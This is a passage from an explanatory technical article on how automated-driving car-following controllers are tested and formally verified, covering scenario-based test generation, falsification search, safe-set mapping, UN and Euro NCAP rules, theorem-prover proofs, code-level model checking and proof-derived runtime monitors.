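| Method | All rules (15 configurations) | Close following (4 configurations) |
|---|---|---|
| STADA | 12 | 4 |
| Random placement, ten times the vehicles | 5 | 1 or 2 |
| Random placement | 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 |
| Language model | 1 or 2 | 0 or 1 |

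STADA exceeded the best alternative's final coverage after 10 to 12 simulations. Adding vehicles at random helped less than one might expect, partly because crowded roads leave little room for lane changes. The language model was a 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote usable code for only three of eight rules, so its result is weak evidence of what current models could do.

(One of the 15 configurations comes from an extra rule that the 80 simulations don't include. The original version required two vehicles to reach an intersection in the same time step, a twentieth of a second, and no method ever achieved this. When Saha and colleagues changed "at the next step" to "eventually", STADA reached it with both agents. A rule can therefore be vacuous simply because its timing is too exact, and a braking rule that required two events in a single time step would have the same problem.)

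Measured coverage depends on what the tester counts. Saha and colleagues also used a coarser measure, which counts only whether a method reached a rule's pre-condition at all. By that measure, even random placement achieves full coverage of close following, although it missed at least two of the four ways in which close following can arise.

The agents' driving behavior limits which rules can be tested. None of the methods could test one rule about overtaking through the opposing lane, because neither agent would overtake that way and the tester can suggest a route but can't make the agent take it.

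The experiment measured how often the simulations reached the pre-conditions, not how often the agents then broke the rules. Twelve out of 15 is therefore a good result for the test generator, but it is not evidence of how safely Interfuser or Transfuser++ follows another car.

### Searching for a failure

A tester who mainly wants to find faults can let a program search for them. The program simulates one concrete scenario, calculates the rule's robustness (the margin by which the drive kept or broke it), changes the speeds or the gap a little, and simulates again. It usually keeps a change that lowers the robustness and continues from there until the robustness is negative, which means the drive broke the rule. Some methods, such as simulated annealing, occasionally accept a change that raises the robustness so that they don't get stuck.

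Pre-conditions can mislead this kind of search. Take the earlier example in which both vehicles travel at 25 m/s, the lead vehicle brakes at 8 m/s², and the ego vehicle brakes at 4 m/s² after half a second. If the program varies only the starting gap, it gets these results:

| Starting gap | Does the braking rule apply? | Smallest gap | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | Yes | 8.4 m | 8.4 m |
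| 58.2 m | Yes | 6.6 m | 6.6 m |
| 55 m | No | 3.4 m | 3.4 m |
| 50 m | No | Crash | 8.2 m |

As the gap shrinks from 60 m, the robustness falls, so the program tries smaller gaps. It soon goes below the safe distance and settles near 55 m, where every run passes vacuously. At 50 m the vehicles collide, but the robustness rises again because the situation is further from meeting the pre-condition. To keep the search away from vacuous passes, the tester can restrict it to gaps of at least 58.2 m or use a measure such as output robustness, which gives vacuous passes an infinite score.

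Without the pre-condition, a program that searches for any violation of "do not crash" will soon find crashes that no controller could prevent. Chou and colleagues exclude these crashes with the controlled invariant set described earlier.

Chou and colleagues measured how much difference the invariant set makes, using a search tool called S-TaLiRo. The rule required a headway of at least 1.7 s and a gap of at least 4 m, and each drive had to start in a state that satisfied it. They ran the search 100 times, with up to 100 simulations each time, on one of the controllers, open-source cruise-control code from the company Comma AI. The tool found a violation in 68 of the searches. A quarter of these apparent faults (17) began outside the invariant set, in states from which no controller could have guaranteed to keep the rule.

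Their own method starts from the boundary of the set, where safety is still possible but with no margin. The lead vehicle then either brakes at the model's limit of 0.97 m/s² or follows a strategy that they calculate by treating the drive as a game in which the lead vehicle tries to force a violation. They tested both methods on 111 starting states from which the lead vehicle can always force a violation. S-TaLiRo found a violation from every state in 43 seconds. The game strategy took 170 seconds but, unlike a random search, is guaranteed to find one.

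The lead vehicle's behaviour made an enormous difference. One simple controller crashed in 9% of the runs that started on the boundary when the researchers did not choose any particular acceleration for the lead vehicle. When the lead vehicle braked at the limit, the same controller crashed in all of them. Comma AI's code never crashed in any of the tests. With the lead vehicle braking at the limit, however, its gap fell below 4 m in 43% of the runs from the boundary and 29% of those from inside the set. (Chou and colleagues connected the 2018 code to a simplified model of a car, and they caution that it might perform differently in a real one.)

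For several controllers, starting inside the set was sometimes at least as hard as starting on its boundary. When the lead vehicle braked, one controller crashed in 29% of runs from the boundary and 40% of runs from inside the set. Chou and colleagues attribute this to a controller with plenty of room first speeding up towards its chosen speed, then coming up behind the slowing lead vehicle too fast. A tester who simulated only tight starting gaps could miss this fault.

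### Mapping where a controller is safe

If a search finds no failure, the tester can report little, because a better search might have found one. Weng and colleagues therefore ask more broadly for which combinations of ego speed, lead speed and gap the controller stays safe.

Weng and colleagues look for a set of states such that every run that starts in the set also stays in it. Their set describes what the controller under test actually does, whereas Chou and colleagues' set depends on what the best possible controller could do. Weng and colleagues treat the controller as a black box. If someone claims that a car is safe at all gaps above 30 m, the tester can choose starting states at random from that region and simulate each one. A single run that leaves the region disproves the claim. If none does, the number of runs determines how confident the tester can be in the result. Weng and colleagues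 calculate that one common choice of confidence and accuracy requires 4,603 runs.

Finding the largest safe set is harder, because nobody has proposed a region to test. The program first covers the whole range of speeds and gaps with a coarse grid. When a run ends in an unsafe state, the program removes the starting point along with any other points whose runs lead there. When a run reaches a safe state that the grid doesn't cover, the program adds that state. Once the set stops changing, the program makes the grid finer and continues.

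Two shortcuts reduce the amount of testing needed. Speeds and gaps can change only a little in one time step, so any run that leaves the set must first pass close to its boundary, and the program can focus on states near it. The program can also make the lead vehicle always brake as hard as possible, since no other behaviour is more dangerous to the car behind. In one experiment, getting the same result with random lead-vehicle behaviour took five times as many samples.

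The first shortcut assumes that the speeds and the gap describe the situation completely. A controller that accumulates past errors, such as a PID controller, may respond differently in two situations with the same speeds and gap. Weng and colleagues recognise that such hidden factors affect their CARLA agents, and treat these factors as random disturbances.

They mapped two of CARLA's built-in driving agents, one "cautious" and one "aggressive", at speeds of up to 16 m/s and gaps of 5.5 to 60 m. For both, the smallest safe gap grew as the ego vehicle went faster or the lead vehicle went slower. The cautious agent was safe in every situation where the aggressive agent was safe, and in some others. The maps took 1,720 and 1,070 seconds of simulated driving.

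But a larger safe set doesn't always mean a better driver. In another experiment, Weng and colleagues compared a car that used the Intelligent Driver Model with one that always braked to a stop at 10 m/s². The braking car's set was about a third larger, because a car that always brakes rarely hits anything in front of it. When they added a third vehicle behind the ego vehicle, the part of the set that concerns this follower was 15% smaller for the braking car. A test with only a lead vehicle would have missed the extra danger to the car behind.

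The number of samples the method needs also grows exponentially with the number of variables used to describe the situation. Two cars in one lane require three variables, and adding a third car raises this to five.

### Scenarios in safety ratings and regulations

Official tests use far fewer situations. Euro NCAP, which gives new cars safety ratings, has long tested automatic emergency braking with a small set of concrete scenarios. For years, its test with a braking lead vehicle had both cars travelling at 50 km/h, 12 m or 40 m apart, with the lead vehicle slowing at 2 or 6 m/s². Every car faces the same situations, so buyers can compare cars. But under the braking rule and the parameters used above, the safe distance at 50 km/h is 23 m, so the rule would apply only to the 40 m tests. Weng and colleagues plotted runs matching Euro NCAP's tests on their map of safe states. They concluded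 that these runs cover too little of the map to establish where a car is safe, and are not dangerous enough to push the car to its limits.

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. Parts of it read like pre-conditions and post-conditions. The system must avoid hitting a lead vehicle that brakes as hard as it can, unless that vehicle has just cut in and left less than the normal following distance. After a cut-in, the system must avoid a collision if, among other conditions, the time to collision when the other car enters the lane is more than the closing speed divided by 12 m/s², plus 0.35 s.

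This amounts to assuming a delay of 0.35 s and braking of 6 m/s². If the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s and a car travelling at 10 m/s cuts in, the limit is 1.6 s, or 24 m. The system would have to handle a cut-in at 30 m but not one at 10 m.

The regulation also uses a reference driver, a model of a competent and careful human, to separate avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones. The reference driver takes 0.4 s to perceive a risk and another 0.75 s to start braking, then builds up to a deceleration of 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) over 0.6 s. The system should prevent any crash that the reference driver could have prevented. In the example with both vehicles at 25 m/s and the lead vehicle braking at 8 m/s², the reference driver needs a gap of about 38 m to avoid a crash.

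Like a controlled invariant set, this standard excludes situations where a crash is unavoidable, but the limit is what a human driver could avoid. A computer that responds in 0.2 s could prevent some crashes that the reference driver can't, but the standard would not require it to.

Anyone who reads a list of scenarios can see what is missing, such as a motorcycle cutting in, and argue for adding it. An explicit rule does not determine which situations to simulate, but everyone who applies it to the same trace reaches the same verdict, and it can also be applied to drives that nobody planned. Regulation 157 needs both scenarios and rules because, without its formula for cut-ins, a tester and a manufacturer could agree on the scenario and still disagree about whether the car should have avoided the crash.

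The newest international rules prescribe less. In June 2026, the UN's forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and manufacturers must demonstrate this through simulation, track tests and road trials. Their simulation tools must also meet credibility criteria. But the rules rely more on a manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a documented argument that the vehicle is safe) and monitoring after sale than on strict pass/fail tests. A Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group explained this in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

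The new UN Regulation is not yet in force. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the countries that have signed the underlying agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027, later than UN News had expected (about a month after the June vote). Regulation 157 continues alongside it, and a Council of the EU paper prepared for the June meeting listed changes to that regulation too. Since 2022, the EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, which include a minimum set of traffic scenarios and requirements for the credibility of simulations.

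Officials are still writing the guidance on what evidence will satisfy the new requirements. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a draft from the spring that was due to be restructured before a meeting in September. Since the regulation sets few pass/fail tests, a manufacturer will have to choose many of its own speeds, gaps and braking rates for car-following and justify them to the approval authority.

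## What can formal verification prove about car-following?

A manufacturer can't simulate every speed and gap. According to *Toward a Driver's License Test for Robotic Cars*, a web page from the computer scientist André Platzer's research group, for any test course, however difficult, some algorithm can pass it and still make systematic mistakes elsewhere. The group instead uses formal verification, in which they describe the car and its surroundings as a mathematical model and prove that no run of the model breaks the rule.

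### A car that must stay above zero

Prebet and colleagues introduce the method with a car so simple that the whole proof fits in a few lines. The car is at position p on a line, and p must stay above zero. The controller sets the speed v directly, choosing a new value at least once every T seconds. A negative speed moves the car towards zero. The controller may choose any speed for which p + Tv is greater than zero.

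For example, if the car is at 10 m and T is 0.5 s, the controller may choose any speed above −20 m/s. At −18 m/s, the car reaches 1 m after 0.5 s. From there, the controller may choose only speeds above −2 m/s.

The proof works by induction over the control cycles. At the start, p is positive by assumption. Suppose that p is positive when a cycle begins and the controller picks an allowed speed v. After t seconds, where t is at most T, the car is at p + tv. If v is zero or positive, this is at least p. If v is negative, p + tv is smallest when t = T, and the controller has already checked that p + Tv is positive. So p stays positive throughout the cycle and is positive when the next one begins.

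The loop invariant here is that p is positive. The argument uses no particular numbers, so it covers every starting position, every allowed sequence of speeds and every pattern of cycle lengths up to T, whereas a simulation run tests only one of each.

Prebet and colleagues write such statements in differential dynamic logic, a language for systems that combine a computer's separate decisions with continuous motion. In words, their theorem about this car is:

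if T > 0 and p > 0, then [(choose any v with p + Tv > 0; move at speed v for at most T seconds)*] p > 0

The star means "repeat any number of times", and the square brackets mean "after every run of this program". The statement has the same parts as a Hoare triple, with the pre-condition on the left, the program in the brackets and the post-condition on the right. A run can end after any number of cycles and at any moment within a cycle, so a post-condition that holds at the end of every run also holds at every moment of the drive.

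The program in the brackets is a control envelope, which describes all the permitted choices without specifying which speed the controller picks. The proof covers every controller that stays within the envelope.

### Two cars in one lane

The car-following model has the same structure. In the symbols used earlier for RSS, v and w are the speeds of the ego and lead vehicles, b is the ego vehicle's guaranteed braking, and B is the hardest braking. Besides the limits on each car's motion described earlier, Prebet and colleagues assume that:

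- the ego vehicle can always brake at b or harder, and b is no greater than B;
- the ego vehicle's controller runs at least once every T seconds, possibly at irregular intervals;
- the lead vehicle may change its acceleration at any time, as often as it likes.

If both cars brake now, the ego vehicle at b and the lead vehicle at B, they stop after v²/(2b) and w²/(2B) respectively. The ego vehicle stops short of the lead vehicle if the gap is greater than v²/(2b) − w²/(2B). With both cars at 25 m/s, b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², that is about 39 m. (As with the RSS formula, comparing the stopping positions is enough because b is no greater than B.)

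The ego vehicle doesn't always want to brake, so the controller also has to know which other accelerations are safe until it next runs. Prebet and colleagues distinguish three cases for the chosen acceleration a, which is negative when the car is braking:

1. The ego vehicle brakes at b or harder. The condition still uses b, because the car may not be able to keep up the harder braking.
2. The ego vehicle brakes more gently than b but will stop within T seconds. The condition uses the actual braking rate.
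3. In all other cases, the ego vehicle must be able to continue at a for T seconds and then stop at b. This adds (1 + a/b)(vT + ½aT²) to the required gap.

The table applies this to the example, with T = 0.5 s.

| Chosen acceleration | The gap must be greater than |
|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 58.2 m |
| 0 m/s² | 51.6 m |
| −2 m/s² | 45.2 m |
| −4 m/s² or harder braking | 39.1 m |

The first row is the RSS safe distance from the earlier example. The third case is a rearrangement of the RSS formula, with the response time in place of T.

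The second case matters only at very low speeds. A car moving at 1 m/s that brakes at 3 m/s² stops after 17 cm. The third formula would give 16 cm, because it treats the car as rolling backwards for the rest of the cycle.

If the chosen acceleration meets none of these conditions, the model replaces it with braking at b or harder.

### No collision, however long the drive

Under the theorem's assumptions, the cars never overlap in any run of the model that starts with no overlap, a gap greater than v²/(2b) − w²/(2B), and the controller due to run.

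The loop invariant is the three-case condition, with T replaced by the time left before the controller must run again. To prove it, we check everything that can happen during a cycle. When the lead vehicle changes its acceleration, the condition still holds because it already accounts for the hardest possible braking. As the cars move, the ego vehicle uses only the distance already allowed for it in the condition, and a lead vehicle that brakes more gently than B leaves extra room. When the ego vehicle's controller runs again, there is still enough room to stop by braking at b, so this fallback is always available, while any other acceleration must first pass the check.

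Prebet and colleagues carried out the proof in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover, which is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. The main proof for following took about 15 seconds and some 21,000 elementary steps. It holds for all values of b, B, T and the other parameters that satisfy the assumptions. They also proved a mirror-image theorem for a car behind the ego vehicle, where the fallback is to accelerate. (To an observer moving at the top speed, a car that speeds up to that speed appears to brake to a stop, so almost the same argument works.)

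The pre-condition excludes starting states from which the lead vehicle could force a crash. Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s with a gap of 30 m. If the lead vehicle braked at 8 m/s² and the ego vehicle could brake at only 4 m/s², no controller could prevent a collision. The theorem therefore does not cover a drive that starts this way, even if the lead vehicle never brakes.

The pre-condition requires a distance of 39 m, which is less strict than the RSS safe distance of 58 m. The distance can be shorter because the pre-condition also requires that the controller is due to run, so the ego vehicle can brake at once. RSS allows for half a second in which the ego vehicle might still be accelerating.

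### From two cars to a highway

*Adaptive Cruise Control* (Loos, Platzer and Nistor, 2011) had already used the requirement on stopping positions to define when one car is "safely behind" another. Its controller made a moving car brake at b or harder unless there was room to accelerate as hard as possible for a whole cycle. In the example above, with a gap of 55 m, the car would have to brake at 4 m/s² or more, while the 2025 model would let it hold its speed.

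Loos and colleagues then extended the proof to any number of cars on any number of lanes. It isn't obvious that the proof can be extended this way, because reaction delays could add up along a line of cars until one runs out of room. Two cars could also change lanes at the same time, one in front of a third car and one behind it, so that the third car has to slow down for one and speed up for the other.

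They built the proof in four stages:

1. In the two-car model, the follower always stays safely behind the leader.
2. In a lane with any fixed number of cars, each car stays safely behind every car ahead of it, not only the next one.
3. Cars may also appear in the lane or disappear from it, as long as a new car appears safely behind the car ahead and safely in front of the car behind.
4. On a highway, a car that changes lanes appears in the new lane, occupies both lanes for a while and then disappears from the old one.

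Only the first stage depends on how the controller works. An engineer who changes the controller therefore has to redo only the two-car proof.

The theorem is about a model in which every car knows which car is directly ahead, receives accurate data within a fixed time and never moves into a gap that is too short. Human drivers often move into gaps that are too short, so the theorem doesn't cover a highway that self-driving cars share with them.

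The web page for *Adaptive Cruise Control* includes a simulation of these rules in NetLogo, the platform that Riaz and Niazi used for their car with artificial fear. In *Adaptive Cruise Control*, the simulation is only a visual aid, because the proof provides the evidence for safety.

### Building a controller from its specification

Another approach is to have a program work out a controller that meets given requirements. Nilsson, Hussien and colleagues did this in *Correct-By-Construction Adaptive Cruise Control* (2016), after translating the requirements of an international standard into linear temporal logic. When the car follows another vehicle, its time headway must always be at least 1 s, and must eventually reach 1.4 s if the car keeps following. On an open road, the car must reach the speed set by the driver. Its brakes may supply at most 0.3 g (about 2.9 m/s²), to keep the ride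 comfortable.

Roughly, the program starts with every combination of ego speed, lead speed and gap that meets the headway limit. It removes any state from which the lead vehicle could force a violation at the next step, whatever the controller did. Removing these states may make others unsafe, so the program repeats the process until no more need to be removed. The remaining states form a controlled invariant set, and the finished controller chooses only actions that keep the car inside it.

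Nilsson and colleagues built two controllers, each using a different method. The first method describes a set of states by its flat boundaries and took just under two minutes. The second divides the states into a fine grid and took about 88 hours, but it can handle requirements with more complicated shapes.

They proved that this design meets its specification in a simple model, provided the lead vehicle stays within certain speed and braking limits. At first they assumed that the lead vehicle never exceeds 20 m/s or brakes harder than 0.97 m/s². When they raised these limits to 35 m/s and 3 m/s², they could guarantee the requirements only from a smaller set of states.

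To check whether the simple model was good enough, the researchers also ran both controllers in CarSim, an industry simulator that describes the car with more than 30 changing quantities. Another car cut in 30 m ahead and slowed down, and both controllers met every requirement. This is a useful check on the model, but it is only empirical evidence from a single run.

### Checking the code

A proof about a design doesn't cover mistakes in the program that implements it, such as a wrong sign or a calculation whose result is too large for the computer to store. Ishii notes that few researchers have applied formal verification to the controller code of a practical self-driving system.

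One solution is to generate the code from the proved model. Strauss and Mitsch narrowed their RSS control envelope to specific controllers and translated these into Python, using steps that preserve the safety proof. This works for new code, but most manufacturers already have their own code.

In *Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers*, Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues (2025) check existing C++ code by extending a method they first tried on cruise control in 2024. They compute a controlled invariant set for a simple model of the traffic. They then use a bounded model checker, which explores every path through a program up to a fixed number of loop repetitions, to search for a state inside the set from which the code's next command would take the car outside it. If no such state exists, a car that starts inside the set stays there, however long the drive.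 The check only has to look 0.2 s ahead because it is the inductive step of a loop-invariant proof.

The tests covered four cruise controllers and three lane-keeping controllers. The model predictive controllers in the table plan several steps ahead and choose the best plan that stays within set limits.

| Controller | Lines of code | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise: proportional | 10 | Counterexample | 3.0 min |
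| Cruise: Intelligent Driver Model | 15 | Counterexample | 5.1 min |
| Cruise: model predictive | 5,521 | Proved | 6.1 min |
| Cruise: neural network | 1,672 | Counterexample | 21.4 min |
| Lane-keeping: proportional-integral | 8 | Counterexample | 2.5 min |
| Lane-keeping: geometric | 12 | Counterexample | 4.9 min |
| Lane-keeping: model predictive | 1,521 | Proved | 7.8 min |

The neural network was too complicated for the bounded model checker, which stopped after an hour without a result. Nenchev and colleagues therefore used the model checker to check the surrounding code with a much smaller network in place of the real one, and checked the real network with a tool designed for neural networks.

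In every counterexample for cruise control, the lead vehicle brakes and the ego vehicle doesn't brake hard enough. A better controller could have guaranteed safety from the same starting state, so the fault lies with the controller. However, a controller that normally keeps a long gap might never reach such a state unless another car cut in, so a counterexample doesn't show how likely a crash is.

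I would also be careful about the result for the Intelligent Driver Model. Nenchev and colleagues print the formula with the gap in the numerator, whereas Treiber and colleagues divide by the gap. As printed, the formula makes a car brake harder when it has more room. This may be only a misprint, but if the code contains it too, the counterexample is not evidence about the original model.

### What a proof leaves out

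The two-car theorem does not apply if any of its assumptions is false. With both cars at 25 m/s and a gap of 40 m, the ego vehicle is safe as long as the lead vehicle brakes at no more than 8 m/s². If the lead vehicle brakes at 10 m/s², the ego vehicle may need a gap of 47 m.

The code-level proofs depend on a much more favourable assumption, that the lead vehicle never brakes harder than 2 m/s². In that model, a gap of 20 m at 25 m/s is safe. If the lead vehicle braked at 8 m/s², an ego vehicle limited to 4 m/s² would need 39 m at that speed, even if it reacted instantly. Nenchev and colleagues say the model predictive controllers succeed largely because they take the specification and its limits into account. This is good engineering, but the controller and the proof then share the same assumption, so neither can be used to detect an error in it.

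The two-car condition also doesn't account for sensor errors, because it uses the true positions and speeds. If both cars are doing 25 m/s and a radar reports a gap of 60 m when the real one is 55 m, the controller may accelerate at 2 m/s², although that is safe only with a gap of more than 58.2 m. Nenchev and colleagues assume perfect perception, Nilsson and colleagues ignore delays and noise, and Loos and colleagues left sensor errors for future work. A designer can add the largest possible error to the required gap, but this doesn't help when the sensor misses the lead vehicle.

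A proof also does not cover road users who are not in the model. The two-car theorem excludes pedestrians and a third car that cuts in. If a car cuts in, it becomes the new lead vehicle, and the guarantee resumes only if the new gap satisfies the pre-condition.

A proof also doesn't cover properties that nobody stated. A parked car satisfies the two-car theorem, because the theorem doesn't require the car to make progress. Nilsson and colleagues do require progress, but they had to decide what the standard means by "maintaining" a headway. It could mean keeping at least 1.4 s, which lets the car drop far back, or staying close to 1.4 s. These readings lead to different controllers, and each can be proved correct under its own reading.

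Finally, a mistake in the model may make it possible to prove a faulty driving controller safe. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) studies two such mistakes and proves conditions that rule them out.

Something like this could happen with the toy car. In differential dynamic logic, we can add a condition that must hold during motion, such as a speed limit. If we add "p > 0", the model stops every run just before the car reaches zero, so the theorem becomes true for any controller, including one that always drives towards zero at full speed.

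A faulty pre-condition can have a similar effect. Strauss and Mitsch's printed model requires the rear car's position to be no greater than the front car's, and the rear position minus the front position to be at least the safe distance. Both can be true only if the cars are in the same place and the safe distance is zero. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the rest of the model subtracts in the right order. But a theorem proved with that pre-condition would be like a vacuous pass in testing.

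### Can the assumptions be tested?

Defenders of formal verification reply that a proof at least makes its assumptions explicit. Nilsson and colleagues argue that once the software provably meets its specification, testers can focus on whether the model is valid and whether the specification captures the intended behavior.

This reply is strong when the assumptions are about numbers. A tester can measure how hard cars brake, how long control cycles last and how well the ego vehicle's brakes work in the rain. If the tester measures a lead vehicle braking at 9 m/s², an engineer can replace 8 with 9 in the two-car theorem and calculate the new distances without a new proof. Nilsson and colleagues' controllers must be recomputed, which takes minutes with one method and days with the other.

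The theorem lists b and B as assumptions, but it doesn't list the assumptions built into the form of the model. The two-car model has one straight lane, and a new acceleration takes effect at once, although real brakes need time to build up force. A careful reader can find these simplifications in the equations. Measurements also can't show that a car will never brake harder than B, so this part of the argument has the same weakness as any other test.

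### All runs of a model or some runs of a program

A runtime check of the braking rule covers only the drive it checks. Kenwright and colleagues obtained a verdict for an emergency stop from 20 m/s, and a stop from 21 m/s would need another run. The two-car theorem covers both speeds and every pattern of braking within the limits.

*Analyzing Many Simulations of Hybrid Programs in Lince* (2025) describes a tool that simulates programs much like those in the proofs, including a cruise controller following a lead vehicle. Running more simulations of such a program tests more speeds and gaps, but even a thousand leave most of them untried, whereas a proof covers them all.

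The runtime check has the advantage of examining the program that drives the car, including its bugs, delays and simulated sensors. If a programmer has swapped two signs in the braking code, the two-car theorem is still true but no longer describes that car. The gap may close to zero in the first run, and the monitor will then report it.

A failed runtime check leaves a recording that an engineer can replay. If someone can't complete a proof in a theorem prover, however, the rule may be false, or it may be true and they haven't yet found the right loop invariant. Strauss and Mitsch therefore use both methods. They use proof instead of simulation to establish that the model is safe, and they use simulation to debug models they haven't yet proved and to gather evidence that the model behaves as they expect.

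## How can a proof supply the conditions to check at runtime?

A monitor can test at runtime whether the program that drives the car stays within the model that the two-car theorem covers. Without a proof, the tester has to invent the conditions, which may be too weak to keep the car safe.

*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) gives the example of a rule that a car must stay at least one foot from other cars. A monitor can test this rule exactly, but by the time it reports a violation, a collision may be inevitable. Late detection is often good enough in ordinary software because the program can stop and let other code handle the error, but a car can't go back and try a different action. The monitor therefore needs a stricter condition that fails while the car still has room to stop.

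### From a proved model to a formula

Mitsch and Platzer (2016) had already shown how to get such a condition from a safety proof. Their method, ModelPlex, turns a model proved safe into a formula relating its variables' values before and after one control step. If the formula is true of the recorded values, the model's controller could have made the same step. The safety proof covers every step that controller can make, so it also covers this one, whatever program computed it.

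Prebet and colleagues apply ModelPlex to their toy car, whose position p must stay above zero and whose control cycles last at most T seconds. If p⁺, v⁺ and t⁺ are the position, speed and clock reading just after the controller has run, the formula is:

p⁺ = p and p + Tv⁺ > 0 and t⁺ = 0

The first part requires the controller to leave the position unchanged, since only motion can change it. The second applies the model's limit to the speed the real controller chose, and the third requires the cycle's clock to restart. Only arithmetic remains in the formula, so a program can evaluate it at every step.

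In the earlier example, with the car at 10 m and T = 0.5 s, a choice of −18 m/s passes because 10 − 9 = 1 is above zero. A choice of −22 m/s fails because 10 − 11 = −1 is not. A monitor for the simpler rule "p > 0" would accept both choices, because the car is still at 10 m when the controller makes them. At −22 m/s the car reaches zero after 0.45 s, possibly before the controller runs again.

For two cars, the formula contains the three-case condition from the theorem. In the earlier example, with both cars at 25 m/s and a gap of 55 m, holding the speed passes because it needs 51.6 m, while accelerating at 2 m/s² fails because it needs 58.2 m. The tester still chooses the braking rates and cycle length, but the proof determines the required distances.

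These formulas use exact real numbers, but computers round. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) therefore describes a further step that turns the formulas into machine code. In *VeriPhy* (2018), Bohrer, Tan and colleagues automated this step with proofs in three theorem provers and tried the resulting code on robot hardware. Prebet and colleagues used a Python version of the approach, without VeriPhy's guarantees about the compiled code.

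### What follows if every step passes

If a drive starts in a state that meets the theorem's pre-condition and every control step passes, the loop invariant holds after each step. The ego vehicle then can't hit the lead vehicle before the next step, provided that both cars move as the model allows. Checking this formula therefore covers the rest of the control cycle as well as the present moment, which is all that checking "gap > 0" covers.

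The proviso about motion needs its own monitor because a controller can choose an acceptable speed and then run too late. The toy car was allowed to choose −18 m/s at 10 m, but if the controller next runs after 0.6 s instead of 0.5 s, the car is already at −0.8 m.

An environment monitor checks whether the model could have produced the change between two successive measurements. Suppose the model assumes that the lead vehicle brakes at no more than 8 m/s². If the measured speed of the lead vehicle drops from 25 to 24 m/s in a tenth of a second, it is braking at 10 m/s². The model could not have produced that change, so the guarantee no longer applies. The ego vehicle may now crash even if all its own actions passed their checks, as in the earlier example with a 40 m gap.

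A bad command is easier to handle than a false assumption about the environment, because a program can discard the command before it reaches the brakes or the throttle. Mitsch and Platzer prove that substituting a permitted action then preserves the loop invariant. Sensors can detect that the environment has violated the model only after it happens. For this case, they prove that a fallback would have kept the model safe if it had started when the violation began. A real monitor acts slightly later, so the designer has to leave some extra distance.

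Environment monitoring can also fail because the simulator doesn't fit the model. Prebet and colleagues found that their simulator departed from the model so often that a strict environment monitor would have switched off one of their protections in most situations. They kept only the check that the current state satisfied the loop invariant, and had to loosen its speed limits because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the specified range. The relaxed check doesn't test the lead vehicle's braking directly, so it may detect excessive braking only once the gap is too short.

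### A test on Autoware

Ishii used the same approach on the controller in Autoware, but derived the monitor by hand. This controller steers the car along a series of waypoints, each with a position and a target speed. A detailed model of it contains trigonometric functions that make a proof difficult, so Ishii proved two properties of a simpler model, in which the controller may choose any curve and acceleration that satisfy certain constraints:

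- The car stays within a narrow band around the arc leading to the waypoint, and whenever it is close to the waypoint, its speed is in the target range.
- While the car is moving and the waypoint is still ahead, some sequence of control actions will bring the car to the waypoint at an acceptable speed.

The monitor checked three constraints, called Init, Feas and Go, on recorded data. Init requires the starting state to satisfy the loop invariant. At each later step, Feas requires the waypoint to lie close enough to the arc the car is following, and the target speed range to be wider than the largest speed change possible in one step. Go limits both acceleration and braking to 1.5 m/s². If the speed is outside the target range, Go also requires enough remaining distance to bring it back into range.

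Ishii ran 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku, Tokyo, in each of two simulators, a lightweight one and AWSIM. The car was stationary at the start and end of every task. Because of planning or control failures, 7 runs in the lightweight simulator and 19 in AWSIM produced no log. Ishii divided the other recordings into overlapping windows, each running from some moment in the drive until the car reached the waypoint it was aiming for at that moment. This gave about 2,700 windows in the lightweight simulator and 2,000 in AWSIM, depending on the accuracy required.

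The next table shows results for three of the 42 accuracy settings. "Reached" means the car came within the position tolerance of the waypoint and within the speed tolerance of its target speed.

| Position and speed tolerance | Simulator | Init failed | Constraints kept, reached | Constraints broken, reached | Constraints broken, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m, 0.8 m/s | Lightweight | 9.4% | 83.9% | 1.1% | 5.7% |
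| 0.2 m, 0.8 m/s | AWSIM | 11.2% | 77.3% | 1.2% | 10.3% |
| 0.05 m, 0.8 m/s | Lightweight | 9.5% | 63.9% | 6.6% | 20.1% |
| 0.05 m, 0.8 m/s | AWSIM | 12.7% | 43.7% | 3.8% | 39.8% |
| 0.2 m, 0.2 m/s | Lightweight | 9.5% | 70.4% | 3.0% | 17.2% |
| 0.2 m, 0.2 m/s | AWSIM | 11.2% | 66.5% | 2.8% | 19.5% |

At every setting, the car reached the waypoint whenever a window satisfied Init and the other constraints. The theorems alone don't guarantee this, because the second establishes only that suitable actions exist, and Autoware might not have taken them.

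Ishii attributes many of the violations to the tolerances. A smaller position tolerance narrows the band around the arc, so the car leaves it more often. A smaller speed tolerance produces more violations of Go. Go also failed often at the loosest settings, which Ishii attributes to the interaction between the two tolerances. Some recorded accelerations reached 2.5 m/s², although the controller's output should have stayed within 1 m/s². Runs also tended to fail on bends with a radius of less than about 5 m. Ishii could not find the cause of the failed AWSIM tasks. Ishii concludes that Autoware follows its waypoints to within about 0.2–0.4 m and 0.8 m/s.

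About a tenth of the windows failed Init, so the theorems don't apply to them. Ishii reports them separately rather than counting them as vacuous passes.

The study shows that a tester can check whether full-scale driving software meets conditions taken from a proof. But it doesn't establish whether Autoware keeps a safe gap, since neither theorem includes a lead vehicle and Ishii left collision avoidance for future work.

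### Three ways to enforce a condition

Ishii's monitor only reported violations afterwards. An enforcer also changes the controller's action. When an action fails the check, the simplest kind of enforcer replaces it with a fallback such as braking.

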